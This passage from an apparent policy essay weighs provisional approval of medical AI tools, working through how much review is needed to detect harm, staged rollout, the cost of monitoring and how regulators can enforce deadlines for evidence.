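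Monitors must first be able to recognise the harm. Suppose ordinary care harms one patient in 1,000 and the tool raises that to two in 1,000. If clinicians review random cases and recognise every harm, they need about 8,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they review 1% of the tool's 50,000 daily uses, or 500 cases a day, this would take 16 days, well within the 183-day limit. If they recognise only one harm in ten, they need about 80,000 cases, which would take 160 days and leave about three weeks to investigate and withdraw the tool.

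The harm also has to appear soon after use. A wrong insulin dose can cause harm within hours, but a cancer that a screening tool missed may not be found for two years. In the starting example, monitoring could not reveal missed cancers within 183 days. A screening programme would need a study before release, or a second reader for each image until the evidence was available.

In the model, harm stops when the tool is no longer used. That is roughly true of a rash from an acne cream, but not of brain damage from an untreated stroke, or of a wrong diagnosis that stays in a patient's record and misleads other doctors. The regulator should give lasting harms a much higher weight, and for deaths and permanent injuries the resulting deadline may be too short for any monitoring system to meet.

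Limiting early use reduces the harm done when these estimates are wrong. Suppose the regulator allows 500 uses a day for 60 days, 5,000 a day for the next 60, and then 50,000. If it detects a harmful tool by day 120, about 330 people will have been harmed in 330,000 uses, compared with about 6,000 in 6 million uses under full release from the start. A good tool would still deliver about 69% of the first year's benefits (6,290 out of 9,125). Staging therefore gives up about 31% of a good tool's first-year benefit, but it prevents about 94% of the harm from a bad one, as long as the early stages include enough patients, and the right kinds of patients, to reveal the problem.

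Somebody also has to pay for the monitoring. If clinicians reviewed 500 cases a day at five minutes each, the reviews would take about 42 hours of their time a day. At $150 an hour, this would cost about $2.3 million a year. A company could pay out of sales, which is part of the attraction for start-ups, but sales may be lower than expected. In 2023, the maker of the German obesity app zanadio filed for insolvency after arbitrators more than halved its price and it owed insurers money. A regulator could require the company to set aside the cost of monitoring before releasing the product, so that monitoring continues if the company fails. This would make the trade less attractive to the firms with the least money, but without it their patients would depend on monitoring that might stop.

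Finally, the regulator needs a credible power to stop sales of the product. Fines help only if they exceed what a company gains by delay. A company that makes $20,000 a day from a product would earn $14.6 million while a study ran two years late, so a $1 million fine would not make it hurry. Automatic expiry of approval is stronger, because sales stop unless the company produces the evidence.

Even then, a regulator may hesitate to let permission expire if hospitals have come to depend on the product. Each hospital should therefore keep enough staff to manage without the product while its permission is provisional, although this reduces the savings that made early release attractive.
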